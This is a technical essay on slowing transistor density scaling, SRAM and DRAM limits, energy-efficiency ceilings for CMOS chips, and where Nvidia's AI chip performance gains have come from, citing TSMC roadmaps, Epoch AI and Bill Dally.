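A13 is A14 shrunk to about 97 per cent of its size in each direction, so the same design takes up about 94 per cent of the area. It appeals to customers because they can carry their A14 designs over almost unchanged.

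In November 2026 TSMC told customers that they could begin designing chips for A14, and promised 14 per cent more speed or 23 per cent less power than N2P, according to *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026). The power saving is smaller than the 30 per cent first advertised, but N2P is already better than N2, the earlier baseline. A summary of a paper for a December conference again used N2 as the baseline and gave 10 to 15 per cent more speed, 25 to 30 per cent less power and about 20 per cent more density for the chip as a whole, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). These figures are roughly the same as those TSMC gave more than a year and a half earlier.

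Volume production of A14 should start in the second half of 2028, according to another Chinese report, 快科技's *台积电1.4nm制程取得重大进展！客户可以开始设计芯片了* (2026). That is roughly three years after N2. For a gain of 20 per cent in three years,

annual growth = 1.2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 6%

doubling time = 3 × ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 11 years

The more exact figure for logic, a 23 per cent increase in density from N2 to A14, works out to 7 per cent a year, or a doubling every ten years. If density doubled every two years, it would grow by 41 per cent a year and nearly triple between N2 and A14. Even at the slower rate that Burg and Ausubel fitted to Intel's chips, a doubling every 33 months, it would increase by a factor of 2.1 over the same period.

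One generation is limited evidence for a growth rate, and these are a manufacturer's own figures. But including A13 gives almost the same rate, with logic density rising by 31 per cent in four years, or about 7 per cent a year.

AI chips may do slightly better. TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and every two years for data centres, where customers care less about cost. A16 and A12 are data-centre processes. TSMC has published no numbers for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, A12 will be about 30 per cent denser than N2P, which reaches volume production some three years earlier. At that rate, density would double in about eight years, but part of the gain comes from the one-off move of the power lines.

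TSMC's competitors are harder to assess, because their 2026 results are mostly about speed and power. Intel's 18A-P, an improved version of its current process, runs 9 per cent faster than the original at the same power. *Intel eyes dual-side power in 1.4nm push against TSMC* (Chen, 2026) reports that Intel is considering power delivery from both sides of the chip for a successor to 14A. Samsung aims to introduce a 1.4-nanometre process in 2029, a year after TSMC. Its version of backside power gives 8 per cent more speed or 15 per cent less power, much like TSMC's, according to *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* (권, 2026). None of this suggests that a rival is about to restore the old pace of scaling.

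### The stall in on-chip memory

SRAM holds the data a processor needs immediately. Each bit takes six transistors. Four form a loop of two inverters that hold each other in their current state, and the other two connect the loop to the wires for reading and writing.

The area of TSMC's SRAM cell has changed very little since the N5 process of 2020, as the French site Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) notes, although logic kept shrinking. A likely reason is that SRAM designers had no spare fins or tracks left to remove, while logic designers still did. A chip repeats the same SRAM cell millions of times, so designers had long since trimmed it to the smallest transistors that work reliably. Very small transistors also differ slightly from one another, and a cell whose two halves don't match may lose its bit.

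TSMC's A14 process should end the stall in SRAM density. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* compares the 0.021-square-micrometre cell of TSMC's 2-nanometre process with a reported target of below 0.017 for A14, a reduction of at least 19 per cent. TSMC's summary for the December conference has since confirmed the target. Even if A14 meets it, SRAM cells will have become only about 24 per cent denser in the eight years from 2020 to 2028, and at that rate a doubling would take about 26 years.

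Memory density also depends on the circuits that read and write the cells, which take up part of each memory block. A cell of 0.021 square micrometres would allow about 48 million bits per square millimetre if nothing else took up space. TSMC's 2-nanometre test memory reached 37.4 million, about four-fifths of that, according to the VLSI Symposium highlights. Better surrounding circuits can therefore raise density without a smaller cell, as they did at 2 nanometres, but they can save at most about a fifth of the remaining area.

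SRAM noticeably affects the density of whole chips. TSMC's figure for chip density assumes a chip that is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and hardly shrink. If logic becomes 23 per cent denser and nothing else changes, the new chip has 0.5/1.23 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.91 of the old area, a density gain of only 10 per cent. If the SRAM also shrinks by 19 per cent, the area falls to 0.85 and the gain rises to 18 per cent, close to TSMC's figure of 20 per cent. Almost half of A14's improvement for a typical chip would thus come from SRAM shrinking again after it had stalled, and A13 does not bring another such improvement.

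### Main memory

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with one transistor to control access. It is much denser than SRAM and once improved faster than logic. For years the industry's roadmap assumed that bits per unit of area would quadruple every three years, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. That pace would give a hundredfold increase in a decade. Since about 2010, density has instead roughly doubled per decade.

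The cause is the capacitor, which must hold enough charge for a circuit at the far end of a long wire to detect. The charge it can hold depends on its surface area, so manufacturers had to make it taller as they shrank its footprint. Capacitors are now extremely thin columns, heading toward a height 100 times their width, and columns of that shape are very hard to etch and to keep from touching.

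Manufacturers hope to get around this by building the cells in layers, as they did with flash memory, which stores files in phones. Kioxia and Sandisk are working towards flash with more than 1,000 layers. Samsung's 2026 demonstration of layered DRAM had 16 tiers, with the capacitors lying on their sides. A capacitor on its side covers more of each layer, so 16 tiers will give less than 16 times the density. SK Hynix has taken a smaller step by standing the transistor upright beneath the capacitor. Its cell covers four squares of the smallest printable size instead of the usual six, which would save a third of the area.

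This kind of 3D DRAM differs from the high-bandwidth memory in today's AI chips, which consists of finished DRAM chips glued into a stack. A stack of eight chips holds eight times as many bits in the same area as one chip, but it also uses eight times as much silicon. Building cells in layers on a single piece of silicon could make each bit cheaper, which matters a great deal during the present memory shortage. Flash is an encouraging precedent, but its cells don't need a capacitor, which is the difficult part of DRAM, so it is too early to count on a similar jump.

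### Cost per transistor

The public evidence is weakest on cost, the subject of Moore's original argument. TSMC publishes density gains but not the prices of its wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips.

If density rises by 20 per cent, a transistor gets cheaper only if the price of a finished wafer rises by less than 20 per cent. When density doubled with each generation, a manufacturer could raise the wafer price by 50 per cent and still cut the cost of a transistor by 25 per cent. A similar price rise for A14 would make each transistor 25 per cent more expensive.

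TSMC's decisions suggest cost is a serious constraint. It has put off high-NA machines because of their price, kept backside power out of its phone processes, and offered N2U to customers who want a small improvement without paying to redesign their chips for A14. The cost of a transistor is probably now falling slowly, if at all.

This matters less for AI chips, because silicon accounts for little of their price. A leading-edge wafer cost around $20,000 in 2021. Its area is about 70,000 square millimetres, so each square millimetre cost about 28 cents. At that rate, the 814 square millimetres of silicon in an Nvidia H100 would cost about $230, before allowing for defects and waste at the wafer's edge. Nvidia's customers pay tens of thousands of dollars for each H100, so doubling the cost of the silicon would not have to raise the price by more than a few per cent.

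### How the forecasts fared

In late 2021, optimists about chip density had a good case. The density of the best chips had doubled every two to two and a half years for half a century, despite repeated warnings that this was about to stop. According to the industry's own forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028, which implied roughly a billion transistors per square millimetre, twenty times the density of Nvidia's chips in 2021. After that, manufacturers could begin to stack layers of logic.

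By late 2025 the case looked weaker. TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which arrived in 2023, had raised the density of the best chips by only about 35 per cent. That left them below the long-run trend, but they had been at least as far below it before some earlier processes arrived, so a jump back towards it still seemed possible. TSMC's roadmap now rules out such a jump for the rest of the decade. To stay on a trend with a doubling time of 2.5 years, A14 would have to be 2.3 times as dense as N2. The billion transistors per square millimetre are also out of reach, because even a doubling every 33 months from the H100's 98 million in 2022 would produce only about 450 million by 2028.

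Forecasts for memory were wrong in both directions. The optimists gave too little weight to SRAM, whose stall turned out to be one of the main obstacles, while DRAM, which some of them had dismissed, kept improving slowly. They also expected one of the proposed replacements for DRAM to succeed because there were so many, but a large number of candidates helps much less than it seems to if nearly all such technologies fail. Little has since been heard of most of them, and the most promising route now is the fairly conventional one of building DRAM in layers.

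The industry roadmap has slipped too. In 2021 it projected that the half-pitch of the finest wires (half the distance from one wire to the next) would reach 8 nanometres in 2028. By 2025 the projected date was 2033, with 7 nanometres following a year later. The 8-nanometre milestone was therefore a year further away in 2025 than it had been in 2021.

### A plateau or a change of method

The slipping date has two possible explanations. One is that nobody can make the wires finer at an acceptable price, and the industry is approaching a plateau. The small gains from A14 and A13 and the long stall in SRAM scaling fit this explanation.

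The newer roadmap supports the other reading. It attributes part of the delay to advanced packaging and to designing cells and processes together, which have made finer wires less urgent. Backside power, for example, shrinks a cell without changing its critical dimensions. Similarly, EUV lithography machines arrived many years late, partly because manufacturers kept finding cheaper ways to get more out of the old ones, and density kept rising in the meantime.

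This time, density has risen much more slowly than it used to, which counts against the second reading. TSMC's figures for whole chips already include the savings from better cells, so they would show density still rising at about its old rate if the substitutes were as good as shrinking.

Packaging is the exception, because density figures don't include it. TSMC's largest packages now cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. By 2028 the company plans to reach 14 times that area, enough for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. That would multiply the number of transistors in a package by about 2.5 in roughly two years, even with no improvement in density. But the customer has to buy the additional silicon, whereas higher density used to fit more transistors on the same amount of silicon. The second reading therefore describes AI hardware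 fairly well, but the first is a more accurate account of transistor density.

"Plateau" is too strong a word if it means that density is about to stop growing. Suppose that A14 and A13 deliver their 31 per cent, that backside power adds 9 per cent, and that CFETs arrive by the mid-2030s and multiply density by between 1.4, as in TSMC's memory cell, and the theoretical maximum of 2. Chips would then be two to three times as dense as N2 in about ten years, and slightly denser still if the wires reach the roadmap's 8 nanometres. Doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 32 over the same period.

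## Physical limits: energy, heat and size

TSMC's plans show transistor density growing slowly until 2029, but they reflect what customers will pay for as well as what physics allows. Physics sets one limit on how short a transistor can be before current leaks straight through it, and another on how little energy an operation can use. The energy limit is more useful for thinking about AI, since it applies to ordinary transistors however manufacturers arrange them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put it about 200 times above the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. (CMOS is the standard way of building logic, from pairs of n-type and p-type transistors.)

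### Why very short gates leak

Dennard scaling ended because some electrons always get over the energy barrier in a transistor that is switched off. A shorter gate increases this leakage because the drain's electric field reaches closer to the source and lowers the barrier.

In a very short channel, electrons also pass through the barrier, by a quantum effect called tunnelling. An electron behaves like a wave that fades inside the barrier without stopping at once, so if the barrier is thin, the electron has some chance of appearing on the other side. For a barrier of uniform height φ and length L, that chance is roughly

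e^(−2L√(2mφ)/ħ)

where m is the electron's effective mass in the material and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Suppose the barrier is 0.3 electronvolts high and the effective mass is a fifth of a free electron's, which are plausible values for silicon. At a length of 10 nanometres, the chance is about 1 in 80 billion. At 5 nanometres it is about 1 in 280,000, which is not far below the share of electrons that get over the same barrier at room temperature (about 1 in 110,000).

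In more detailed models, the problems begin at similar lengths. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014) describes the gate losing control of the channel at around 10 nanometres. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues found in *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm* (2013) that tunnelling becomes a major limit below 8 nanometres. They also simulated a partial remedy, which is to strain the crystal or change its orientation. Either can make the electrons effectively heavier, and a larger m in the formula means less tunnelling.

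Commercial gates have not reached these lengths. The industry's 2016 roadmap projected that they would stop shrinking at about 12 nanometres, with a gate pitch of 24 nanometres, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. The metal contact between neighbouring gates would take up nearly half of that pitch, so shortening the gate alone would save little space. Lammers, a contributor to Semiconductor Digest, reports that Intel researchers have since built a nanosheet transistor with a 6-nanometre gate.

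Predictions of when transistors will stop shrinking have a poor record. IRDS (2016) projected that the main dimensions would level off around 2024, and the 2022 edition projected 2028.

### A projection of the fastest possible GPU

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, estimated how fast a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip most AI runs on, could become if transistors stopped shrinking at roughly the size of an atom. The model works as follows:

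1. It relates the speed of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to their number of cores and their process size, the number in the name of the process node. In the fitted equation, doubling the cores makes a GPU 89 per cent faster, and halving the process size makes it 32 per cent faster.
2. It extends the past trends in both quantities.
3. It stops the process size at a limit, usually between 0.7 and 3 nanometres.
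4. After that, designers can add cores only by building each from fewer transistors, until they reach a second limit based on the leanest cores in past GPUs.

Over 1,000 runs with different limits, the median dates for the two stops were 2030 and 2033. Speed levelled off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, on sale since 2026, does 1.3 × 10¹⁴ such operations per second according to Nvidia's datasheet, which puts it just inside the projected range. But as Lockwood notes, one Rubin "GPU" is two full-size chips in a package, and each chip alone falls below the range. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured growth of 36 per cent a year. At that rate the package would reach the top of the range in about 2033, when the model projects that progress will stop. The projection is consistent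 with the hardware so far, but it hasn't been tested much.

It also describes a kind of arithmetic that matters less and less for AI. Epoch AI left out tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, usually at lower precision. With its tensor cores, Rubin does 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 30 times its 32-bit figure, and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ in a 4-bit format for training, about 270 times its 32-bit figure.

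Using process size to measure the distance to the limit is a more basic problem. The 0.7-nanometre limit is the actual width of a fin in a 2020 prototype, made from a single layer of molybdenum disulphide, whereas process size is only a name. Epoch AI defended the substitution because the names had shrunk in step with the smallest real dimensions, but that need not continue. The technology site Wccftech reports that the names on Imec's roadmap fall below 0.2 nanometres by 2046, which is smaller than the 0.5 nanometres over which silicon's crystal pattern repeats.

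Transistor density is also growing much more slowly than the model assumed, so chips may not reach the model's ceiling on time. But the model leaves out stacked chips, which could take performance past that ceiling. I would not put much weight on either end of the range.

### The minimum energy of an operation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which reduces the entropy of the memory. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is

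E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, the output does not reveal which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it.

Real operations cost far more, as energy figures that Ho and colleagues collected show.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
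|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. The chance that heat flips a bit falls with the height E of the barrier between 0 and 1, roughly as e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so there are nearly 5 × 10²⁷ chances for a flip each year. Reducing the expected number of flips to one a year requires a barrier of about 64 kT, or 90 times the Landauer limit.

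Wires account for much of the rest. Sending a signal means charging the wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and this has hardly changed since at least 2007. At 0.7 volts, charging one centimetre of wire takes about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than three times the energy of the 16-bit operation in the table. Shrinking the transistors doesn't reduce this energy unless it also shortens the wires.

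Reading one 16-bit number from memory (DRAM) takes more than 500 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Chip designers therefore try to use each number many times before fetching another.

### An estimate of the headroom

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient a CMOS chip could become if engineers optimised everything for energy. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, about the lowest precision that seems practical for AI, and split the energy of one operation into two parts:

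energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per unit length × voltage²)

They gave each input a wide range.

| Input | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates that allow for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A lean 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch each time; control circuits add more |
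| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one for each switch |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | About five times the gate pitch |
| Capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | Today's value, or an optimistic tenfold improvement |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Theory allows 0.036 V, but complex circuits would be too unreliable |

Ho and colleagues left out leakage after checking its size, but *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, says leakage now dominates a chip's heat. Ho and colleagues have the better evidence. An H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts of its 700-watt budget at the leakage rates of older flat transistors, but only about a hundredth of a watt at a rate measured for finFETs.

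Drawing many random values from these ranges gave a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed the energy of an operation grows with the square of its precision, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling at 16-bit precision is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

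The headroom estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The squared-precision rule is also uncertain, because halving the precision on real chips roughly doubles the speed instead of quadrupling it, as the rule implies.

The estimate is probably too optimistic for AI chips because it includes the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits but not the movement of data to and from main memory. At the ceiling, one operation would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so reading a single bit from today's DRAM would use as much energy as 23,500 operations. Unless memory improves along with logic, data movement will use most of the energy long before the arithmetic reaches its limit.

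An efficiency ceiling also caps how much computing a dollar can buy, even if chips become free. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² 16-bit operations at the ceiling. But electricity is still a minor cost. Ho and colleagues estimate that it comes to about $3,000 over five years for an H100 that sold for $30,000, so hardware could become about ten times cheaper before electricity cost as much as the chip.

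### How long the headroom would last

At 16-bit precision, leading AI chips have become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, as Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found. At that rate the headroom lasts

ln 207 / ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years

counted from the H100's release in 2022, so until about 2038. Moving the ceiling by one standard deviation gives 11 to 21 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40 per cent but pairs it with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to only 29 per cent a year. At 29 per cent, the headroom would last about 21 years.

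Growth in energy efficiency at fixed precision appears to have slowed already, judging by the Rubin GPU. Nvidia's datasheet uses 1,800 watts per GPU, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2,300. Depending on which is right, Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as the H100 did four years earlier. Growth of 40 per cent a year would have multiplied efficiency by 3.8 over that time.

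The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rubin, which Nvidia designed mainly for lower precision. At 8 bits the improvement is about 2.7 to 3.4 times, much closer to the trend. But Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits, so designers can't keep lowering precision. Physical limits would allow the trend to continue for up to sixteen years, but it could easily fade sooner.

### Power or transistors

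If manufacturers pack in more transistors without cutting the energy each one uses, the chip eventually becomes too hot to run them all at once. Engineers call the transistors that must stay off *dark silicon*. At constant voltage and clock speed, a full generation of shrinking fits twice as many transistors into the same area but cuts the energy of each switch by only about 30 per cent, so heat per unit area rises about 1.4-fold. (Heat per unit area would double if the clock sped up along with the transistors.) With the same cooling, about 30 per cent of the chip would have to stay off after one generation and half after two.

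In late 2021, two writers on AI hardware disagreed about whether power already limited AI chips. One had forecast that transistor density could rise about twentyfold by 2028 and that AI performance would rise with it. The other replied that GPU designers were already short of power, not transistors, so doubling density without improving efficiency would only double the dark (unpowered) share of the chip. The critic added that even a 350-watt graphics card had been a big step for Nvidia, and that most of the energy went into moving data, where smaller transistors save little.

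The forecaster answered that GPUs run far above their most efficient speed. Halving the power of a top desktop GPU reduces its performance only slightly, and laptop versions of the same chips are much more efficient. Designers could therefore use extra transistors by running all of them more slowly.

A chip's power use varies with frequency times voltage squared, and a slower chip can use a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to frequency, power falls with the cube of frequency. A chip with twice as many transistors could then run at 79 per cent of the original speed on the same total power and do 59 per cent more work. Lowering the voltage stops working once it gets close to the transistors' threshold, and the forecaster conceded that exponential growth would soon reach that limit.

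The critic has mostly turned out to be right. At 16-bit precision, Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 but uses 2.6 to 3.3 times as much power, so most of the gain came from extra electricity. But the forecaster was right that better cooling could raise the power limit, since Nvidia now cools its Rubin racks entirely with liquid.

Slower shrinking also makes dark silicon less of a threat, because energy savings can now offset the rise in density. By TSMC's figures, moving a design from N2 to A14 at the same speed cuts its power by more than its area, so heat per square millimetre would fall by 10 to 16 per cent.

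The critic also gave a 65 per cent chance that standard AI chips would do ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10 per cent chance of a hundredfold gain. The forecaster thought this too optimistic, and at constant precision it probably was. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as many operations per joule as the A100, the leading chip when the two argued, and Rubin does no better at 16 bits. But in its 4-bit training format, Rubin does 20 to 25 times as many operations per joule as the A100 did at 16 bits. The critic had expected about a factor of two from better transistors and five from low-precision circuits, so it seems fair to count the tenfold forecast as already correct.

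### What could lie beyond the ceiling

The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers conventional digital chips, which throw away the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches. Several other approaches could be more energy-efficient, though some are much closer to practical use than others.

Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so the Landauer limit does not apply to it. It also recovers most of the energy in each wire by charging and discharging it gradually. The energy lost per switch is inversely proportional to the switching time, so a circuit that switches ten times more slowly loses about a tenth as much. Designers would need many more of these slower circuits to do the same work in the same time, and would have to rethink how to synchronize signals. Researchers have demonstrated reversible computing only on a very small scale.

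Optical links are much further along. Light loses little energy over distance, so an optical link uses most of its energy converting the signal at each end. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's network switch with built-in optics is in full production. The switch moves data between machines but does no arithmetic. Start-ups are working on chips that multiply with light, but AI developers don't yet rely on them.

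Analog chips represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so a grid of resistors can multiply many numbers at once where it stores them, which removes much of the data movement. But noise limits the precision, and software written for digital chips would need adapting. The 2021 critic considered brain-like analog chips an unpredictable factor and doubted that they would run current AI models well.

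Manufacturers already routinely stack memory in three dimensions. Stacking logic shortens the wires but does not reduce the energy each transistor uses to switch, and the heat from all the layers has to leave through much the same surface as the heat from one. The 2021 forecaster imagined a block 30 millimetres square with 100 layers of logic and nearly 100 trillion transistors. If each layer gave off as much heat per square millimetre as an H100, the block would produce about 77 kilowatts. Cooling channels inside the stack might remove some of that heat, but tall stacks suit memory better because most memory is idle at any moment.

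None of these limits restricts how many chips people can build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace it would grow 207-fold, the full estimated headroom, in less than six years. Electricity use would also rise, because computing power is already growing faster than efficiency, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

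## Where the performance of AI chips now comes from

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about a thousand times as many operations per second as the K20X, the company's leading data-centre chip ten years earlier. Speed doubled about ten times over that period, while transistor density doubled about three times. Engineers got most of the gain by making each operation simpler and reducing the energy wasted on overhead. Those methods also have limits, which matter more now that density grows by only about 6 per cent a year.

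### Nvidia's account of the gain

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), divided the thousandfold gain into factors of 16 from number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from the manufacturing process and 2 from sparsity.

A number format is the pattern of bits in which a chip stores a number. The K20X did its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, whereas the H100 can use 8-bit ones, which are much less precise but good enough for many neural networks. Shorter numbers take much less work to multiply. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, while multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four. Binary multiplication works the same way, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule)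 and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much.

A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers it needs, however much arithmetic follows. Nvidia therefore introduced complex instructions, which each do more arithmetic and so use less of this energy per operation.

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for the arithmetic | Total energy per operation |
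|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications and four additions | 8 | 6 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 grids and add the result to a third | 128 | 110 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, perform the last of these. Energy per operation falls about fourteenfold from the top row to the bottom, close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

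Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero, so a developer can set two in every group of four to exactly zero and retrain the others to compensate. If the four weights are 0.9, 0.02, −0.7 and 0.01, the chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7 and their positions, and does two multiplications instead of four. Having the same number of zeros in every group keeps the work regular enough for the hardware. Nvidia's peak figures count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, so a developer who doesn't set weights to zero this way gets half the advertised speed.

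That leaves the manufacturing process, which went from 28 to 5 nanometres and supplied only 2.5 of the 1,000.

Dally (2026), in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and found a gain of about 5,000-fold in twelve years. Number formats now account for a factor of 32, the process for 3 and sparsity for 2. Another factor of 2 comes from joining two full-size chips into one Blackwell "GPU", where Dally admitted "we kind of cheated a little bit". That leaves a factor of about 13 for complex instructions.

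Performance rose about fivefold from Nvidia's H100 to Blackwell. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 2, adding a second chip contributed another factor of 2, and the manufacturing process contributed only 1.2. Adding a second chip is much less valuable progress than the other two changes because it roughly doubles the silicon Nvidia has to make.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so two tricks were needed to preserve accuracy. The first is to narrow the range those values cover. Suppose most weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but a few reach 0.8 in either direction. Spreading 16 values over the full range leaves gaps of about 0.11 between them. Moving every weight outside −0.2 to 0.2 to the nearest end of that range shrinks the gaps to about 0.03, which reduces error by more than the few altered weights add. Dally says that choosing the cut-off well makes 4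 bits almost as accurate as 6. The second trick is to give every 16 numbers their own scale, so that one large weight doesn't reduce the precision of a whole layer. Each scale takes 8 bits, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number.

### How much shrinking contributed

Dally's figure for the process measures energy saved, since he compared performance per watt, and is a poor guide to how many more transistors fit on a chip. He estimates that wire spacing fell by slightly less than a factor of 3 between the 28- and 4-nanometre processes. If spacing falls by that much in both directions, nearly nine times as many transistors fit into the same area.

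Transistor counts show a similar pattern. The K20X had about 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, eleven times as many, on a chip roughly one and a half times as large. At the K20X's density, an H100 would cover about 6,000 square millimetres, around seven times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

The two chips' peak speeds give another way to split the same thousandfold gain. According to Epoch AI, the K20X does 3.9 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without tensor cores or sparsity, and the H100 does 67 trillion, a 17-fold gain with no change of format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that the H100 is about 30 times as fast on 8-bit integers as on 32-bit numbers. Sparsity doubles that again.

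| Source of the gain | Dally's split | Split by peak speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process (Dally), or everything that speeds up 32-bit arithmetic | 2.5 | 17 |
| Number formats and complex instructions | 200 | 30 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Smaller transistors account for only part of the factor of 17. The H100 is also a bigger chip than the K20X, with a faster clock, and its power rating is 700 watts compared with 235, so a factor of 3 came with higher power use. The remaining factor of nearly 6 is still more than twice Dally's figure, although some of it must come from better circuit design.

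The two splits differ because the gains depend on one another. Power is usually what limits an AI chip, so it makes sense to count energy, and shrinking transistors did rather little to reduce the energy per operation. But Nvidia also needed space for the tensor cores. Narrower number formats freed some of it, since in Dally's figures an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up about 4 per cent of the area of a 32-bit floating-point one. That 27-fold saving is much smaller than the speedup from the K20X to the H100, which is 500-fold even without sparsity. "Process 2.5×" is therefore a fair estimate of the energy saving but seriously underestimates what density made possible.

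### What shrinking adds when memory stands still

Another way to isolate the effect of shrinking is to imagine the same chip design on a newer process. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, did this for the move from 12 to 3 nanometres, using Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a whole task to the speed of its parts. The study sorts a program's running time into three shares:

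- r_c, time limited by arithmetic
- r_b, time limited by how fast data arrives from main memory
- r_l, time limited by other delays

If a new chip speeds up these parts by factors s_c, s_b and s_l, the whole program speeds up by

speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

The study assumes that 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits fit on the chip and that each runs 2.17 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. It holds memory bandwidth fixed, because manufacturers can attach the same memory to an old chip or a new one, so s_b is 1. For the other delays, a middle assumption is that speed grows with the square root of the number of circuits, which makes s_l about 2.6. With shares of 64, 26 and 10 per cent, meant to represent large language models,

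speedup = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

People would once have expected three generations of doubling to give an 8-fold speedup. Most of the shortfall comes from time spent waiting for memory. Even if arithmetic and the other delays took no time, the program would run only 3.8 times as fast (1/0.26).

The study presents 2.9 as a best case, but its own measurements suggest that the gain could be somewhat larger. Amdahl's law uses shares of running time on the old chip, whereas the study's 64 per cent is for a hypothetical 3-nanometre chip. On Nvidia's 12-nanometre V100, arithmetic took 72 per cent of the time for the language model BERT and 80 per cent for a speech recogniser, which gives speedups of 3.2 and 4.5. The figure of 14.5 takes little account of heat, however, which pushes the estimate too high. On the study's scaling figures, the extra circuits would use nearly three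 times as much power even at the same clock speed.

The formula did reasonably well when the researchers used it to predict how much faster Nvidia's A100 would be than the V100. For BERT, it predicted a speedup of 2.3 times, and they measured 2.1. The test used the real bandwidth of both chips, so it checks how the formula combines the parts but not the assumption that bandwidth stays fixed.

Assuming fixed bandwidth is right for isolating the effect of transistors, but it understates how useful they are in practice, because extra transistors help more when memory improves alongside them. If bandwidth doubled as well, the formula would give 4.7 instead of 2.9.

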